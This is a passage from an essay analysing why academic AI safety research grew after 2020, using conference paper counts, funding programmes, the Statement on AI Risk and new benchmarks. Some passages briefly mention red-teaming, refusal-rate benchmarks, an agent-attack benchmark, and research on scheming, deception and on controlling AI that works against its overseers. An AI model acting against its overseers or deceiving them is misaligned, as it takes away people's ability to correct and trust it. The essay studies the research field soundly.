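| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3 | Doubt about AGI; no systems to study |
| September 2021 | TruthfulQA and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appear | Lack of benchmarks and well-posed problems |
| January 2022 | OpenAI makes models trained on human feedback its default | Lack of practical use |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Doubt, lack of systems and lack of practical use |
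| February 2023 | The National Science Foundation (NSF) invites safety proposals | Lack of money |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers sign the Statement on AI Risk | Stigma |
| March 2024 | The SafeBench competition opens | Lack of benchmarks |

Conference papers appear months after researchers finish them, so submission deadlines are a better guide than conference dates to what could have influenced them. NeurIPS usually takes submissions in May, ICML around the end of January, and ICLR in September or October of the previous year. The last deadline for the 2020 conferences fell about a week after the GPT-3 paper came out. GPT-3 therefore explains almost none of the rise from 9 to 26 safety papers that year. The largest subject was adversarial robustness, which was growing for other reasons.

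The submission deadlines for the 2022 conferences all passed at least six months before ChatGPT's release, so the increase from 31 to 48 safety papers can't be due to ChatGPT either. It is less clear whether ChatGPT contributed to the doubling in 2023. The ICLR deadline fell before the release and the ICML deadline about two months after it, so teams could comfortably have started a new project in response only for NeurIPS. The number of safety papers then rose from 101 to 370 in 2024, when all three deadlines came after ChatGPT, the NSF call and the Statement on AI Risk.

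Modest growth began before ChatGPT, and very fast growth began about a year after its release. Capable language models were the first of the changes after 2020. Some benchmarks already existed by then, such as the AI Safety Gridworlds, which DeepMind released in 2017.

### New money

In 2023, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* call for research proposals offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it, so a private donor provided about a quarter of the government program's funding.

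The terms suited universities far better than those of the 2015 grants. A smaller project could receive up to $800,000 over three years and a larger one up to $1.5 million over four. That was enough to pay for two or three students at a time, while most of the 2015 projects could hardly afford one.

NSF's call for proposals also warned that testing a system on a fixed set of examples gives only limited assurance about how it will behave in unprecedented conditions, so a good benchmark score was not enough. Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for their system, list the assumptions behind their safety claim, and test that claim. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of higher accuracy on standard tasks. It was therefore asking for well-posed problems, which a researcher could supply without a benchmark.

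NSF announced the first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million, in October 2023. Researchers at Harvard proposed a theory of the near-term and long-term safety of systems such as ChatGPT, and a team from UCLA and Illinois planned to check programs that generate text or other sequences. Most of the other projects concerned robots, vehicles or power systems, including one at the University of Virginia that would look for rare situations that make self-driving software fail. Most of the 11 projects are adjacent safety work, although the call listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" as a failure that research should prevent, which is close to the worry about misaligned AGI.

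This money came too late to have caused much of the growth. The first awards came after the ICLR 2024 deadline and left new projects only about three months before ICML's. The programme was also small for NSF, which spent over $800 million on AI in the 2023 fiscal year, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*.

Private money continued to matter more. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, some of it at universities. AI companies also began to contribute. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up a fund of over $10 million in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

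### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published a signed one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement, and called 2023 a watershed. He said that for most of his time in the field, the subject had been taboo and researchers had "feared for their careers if they talked about it."

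Krueger had good reason to think well of his own project, but an article he wrote just before it supports him. The article, from April 2023, asked why so many researchers dismissed the danger and described the White House press secretary struggling not to laugh at a question about AI killing everyone. The statement appeared the following month, signed by Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers. That October, Dawn Song and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley, Frank Hutter, Jeff Clune and other well-known professors put their names to *Managing AI Risks* (2023), a paper whose subjects include losing control of advanced systems. A doctoral student could now cite famous researchers when raising the danger.

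Some signatories did not expect machines to take over. Within days of signing, Schneier expressed doubts in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023). His concern was that AI and robots act directly on the physical world and that a single flaw can expose every copy of a system to attack. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

The timing fits the stigma explanation fairly well, since the largest jump in papers came the year after the statement. But researchers could write about getting chatbots to refuse dangerous requests without mentioning extinction, so they did not need anybody to lift the taboo. There was also less misunderstanding to correct than one might expect, because NLP researchers had guessed their colleagues' views on AGI and catastrophe almost exactly in 2022. The statement may have mattered most to people who already agreed with it and had been waiting for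 somebody more senior to speak.

### New benchmarks and prizes

TruthfulQA, which researchers at Oxford and OpenAI released in September 2021, was one of the first widely used benchmarks for a safety problem in language models. It has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, such as the effects of cracking your knuckles a lot. The largest models of the time generally did worst, because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly. This made the benchmark useful to safety researchers, since building a bigger model did not raise the score.

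If a lack of benchmarks had been the main obstacle, the number of papers should have started rising quickly from about 2022. It rose from 31 in 2021 to 48 in 2022 and 101 in 2023, but this increase was small compared with what came next. However, one benchmark, TruthfulQA, could not have made research possible across the whole field, and many of the papers that used it may fall under the classification's separate class for truthfulness and reliability.

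SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, came later. Its announcement, *$250K in prizes*, gives an opening date of 25 March 2024, which was after the deadlines for two of that year's three conferences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winners.

One of the $50,000 winners was AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents still do their jobs when someone attacks them. According to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*, the company developed it with ETH Zurich and presented it at NeurIPS 2024. The conference deadline was about two months after SafeBench opened, so the team had probably begun before it heard of the prize. In this case, the competition mostly rewarded a benchmark that researchers would have built anyway. The number of entries is more impressive, since it suggests that by 2025 many teams could build a benchmark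 for a safety problem.

Chatbots made safety much easier to measure. A researcher could now send a model 500 harmful requests and report the percentage it refused. Researchers could agree that 95% was better than 60% without agreeing about AGI or what an ideal agent would do. A defender of the benchmark account can fairly say that safety became measurable with the arrival of chatbots, not with any single dataset. But chatbots also gave companies a commercial reason to want higher refusal rates.

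### Usefulness, curiosity or fear

Krueger thinks researchers took up alignment because it had become practically valuable, not out of curiosity or fear of extinction. GPT-3 could do many things that only a skilled user could get it to do, so making it follow instructions became a problem worth money. Krueger had always been surprised that so few researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, because the field raised deep, unfamiliar questions of a kind that scientists usually enjoy and that he thought were otherwise rare in AI.

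Training on human feedback solved much of that problem. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A company could therefore improve its product more with an alignment method than with much more computing power. Krueger recalls that within a few years most researchers accepted that alignment was a problem but said it was not an existential risk.

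He describes fear as a second wave. From 2021, and more so in 2022, professors who had been in AI at least as long as he had told him they were seriously worried about extinction and asked what they should do. Even then, some hinted at the subject first to see how he would react.

The paper counts support the main part of this account, though not its dates. Krueger dates the surge of interest to 2020, but little of it appears in conference papers before 2023. He may have noticed students' questions well before those students published anything.

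The subjects of the papers are more informative. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 457 are about training models to behave as intended, 286 are about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), and 199 are about safeguards. Together these make up 40% of the total, and all three subjects are clearly useful to a company selling a chatbot. The classification found only 34 papers on scheming and deception, 27 on agent foundations, and nine on control, the study of how to use a system safely even if it is working against its overseers.

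Funding and affiliations give a similar picture. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* looked for a known safety organisation or funder behind each paper whose full text was available:

| | 2019 | 2026, without NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a known safety organisation or funder | 5 | 150 |
| Papers without one | 4 | 804 |

About 85% of the increase came from papers with no such connection. These connections are only a rough guide to motive, and the search missed perhaps a tenth of them. But including the missed ones would add fewer than 20 papers to the 150, too few to change the overall result.

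Existential-risk-motivated work probably grew as well. The share of accepted papers with a known connection rose nearly sevenfold, from 0.2% to about 1.3%. If the 37 academics estimated for 2019 had multiplied as fast as the number of these papers, there would be about 1,100 by 2026. If they had doubled every three years, as the full-time researchers did between 2022 and 2025, there would have been about 150 by 2025. The range is very wide, but even the lower figure is a fourfold increase.

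Some observers had expected such growth. In the discussion under *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, one commenter argued that a paper at a serious AI conference usually has to show that something works or use theory to explain something already observed. The commenter therefore expected academics to study present systems, and couldn't imagine anyone publishing enough on controlling a fully autonomous AI to fill a dissertation. Another predicted that most of the work would be near-term and do nothing to prevent extinction, but that because academia is so large, perhaps 0.05% of it would be critical. Nobody can check the 0.05% figure yet, but the rest of the forecast looks fairly good.

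### How each explanation fares

The shortage of advisors ended too quickly for newly trained professors to have filled it. Starting from a handful of professors, it should have taken until about 2030 to train enough new ones to supervise hundreds of papers a year. Existing professors seem to have changed subject instead. Transformer reports that the demand for advisors pushed some NLP researchers to take up mechanistic interpretability, and quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on why: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." So before 2021, universities probably had plenty of people with the skills to supervise safety research, but few who wanted to.

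Interpretability again counts against the benchmark account, because it still lacks an agreed score yet is the largest subject, with 657 papers, and overtook adversarial robustness in 2023. It also counts slightly against Krueger's account, because companies have a less obvious commercial use for interpretability than for safeguards. Ordinary academic motives, such as students' interest and the availability of grants, may explain its growth better than either account.

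Agent foundations is a more useful comparison because only some conditions improved for it. Its practitioners gained respectability after 2023, and donors had more money than ever. But language models did little to make its theorems easier to state or score, or more useful to a company. The field produced only 27 conference papers in eight years. If stigma and a lack of money had been the main obstacles, it should have grown more. Some donors may have lost interest in it, and its researchers often publish elsewhere, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

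The safety community's own efforts also do not explain well where the growth came from. In ETO's *AI safety*, the broad count of articles by American authors rose 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 365% for China and 1,481% for India. The donors, forums and training programmes concerned with extinction are mostly in the United States and Britain. India started from a low base, and AI research in general grew quickly in both China and India, but many researchers took up these topics without any encouragement from that community.

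### Why the timing is weak evidence

All these conditions changed within about four years, and better language models helped change nearly all of them. ChatGPT gave sceptics a reason to expect AGI sooner, and in the AI Impacts surveys the forecast date for a 50% chance of AGI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Students could also experiment on ChatGPT, companies had a product to protect, and reviewers could see failures for themselves. GRASP Lab, a University of Pennsylvania robotics group in the NSF programme, introduced its project by referring to ChatGPT's release, even though the programme mostly funded work on other kinds of systems.

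The share of papers with a known safety connection rose nearly sevenfold, but we can't tell from that figure alone which pass rates in the hurdle model changed. The pass rate at each of the five hurdles could have risen by about 47% (1.47⁵ ≈ 6.9), or one pass rate could have risen nearly sevenfold while the others stayed the same.

Some hurdles were too small to explain the growth by themselves. A pass rate can't go above 100%, so removing a hurdle that half of researchers already cleared could at most have doubled the field. To produce sevenfold growth alone, a hurdle must have stopped more than about 85% of the people who reached it. Lack of belief did stop that many, on the stricter definitions of a believer from the 2016 survey. Difficulty publishing probably did not, if the earlier estimate is right that removing it would have less than doubled the field. This reasoning also assumes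 that growth in papers reflects growth in researchers.

Another, simpler confounder is that a large part of machine learning moved to language models in 2023 because they worked so well. Someone who had spent years on image recognition had to choose a new topic, and safety was one of many options. The conference counts don't show whether safety also grew as a share of papers about language models, so they can't be used to separate the effect of this shift from a specific interest in safety.

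Nobody seems to have looked for a case where only one condition changed, which would allow a cleaner test. An example would be two similar departments, only one of which received safety money in 2018, with records of what the students in each went on to study.

### Obstacles that remain

Academics who want to work on safety now face problems that hardly existed before 2021. The publication Transformer estimates that training one of the most capable models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department can pay. Companies also keep their best models closed. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced systems, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth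 of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

Few of these problems can explain the earlier shortage of safety research. In 2018 a university group could train a respectable language model on a handful of chips, and theoretical work, such as proving a theorem about off-switches, needed none. Academics were never again in such a good position to compete with companies, but hardly any of them used it to work on safety. The research then grew fastest in the years when they were falling furthest behind in computing power. This suggests that a lack of interest had held academics back much more than a lack of equipment.

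Companies have also changed. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure. Another former employee described a later system in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, which discouraged people from starting some projects. A graduate worried about AI risk who chose OpenAI over a university in 2018 would have given up less freedom than one who did so in 2025.

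Supervision is still scarce, at least in the training programmes. MATS's *Summer 2026* programme had 100 mentors, compared with seven in 2022, but could make offers to only 126 of its 2,203 applicants, or about 6%. In 2015, by contrast, funders had money and worried about finding enough good applicants.

Peer review has improved least. It is slow, unpaid and unpopular, and enough reviewers now have ChatGPT write their reviews that ICML has publicly condemned the practice. Some safety researchers expect AGI so soon that they consider writing papers a waste of time. Yet the number of safety papers rose a hundredfold while acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%. Reviewers with much the same habits as before accepted many safety papers once those papers included experiments on systems the reviewers used themselves.
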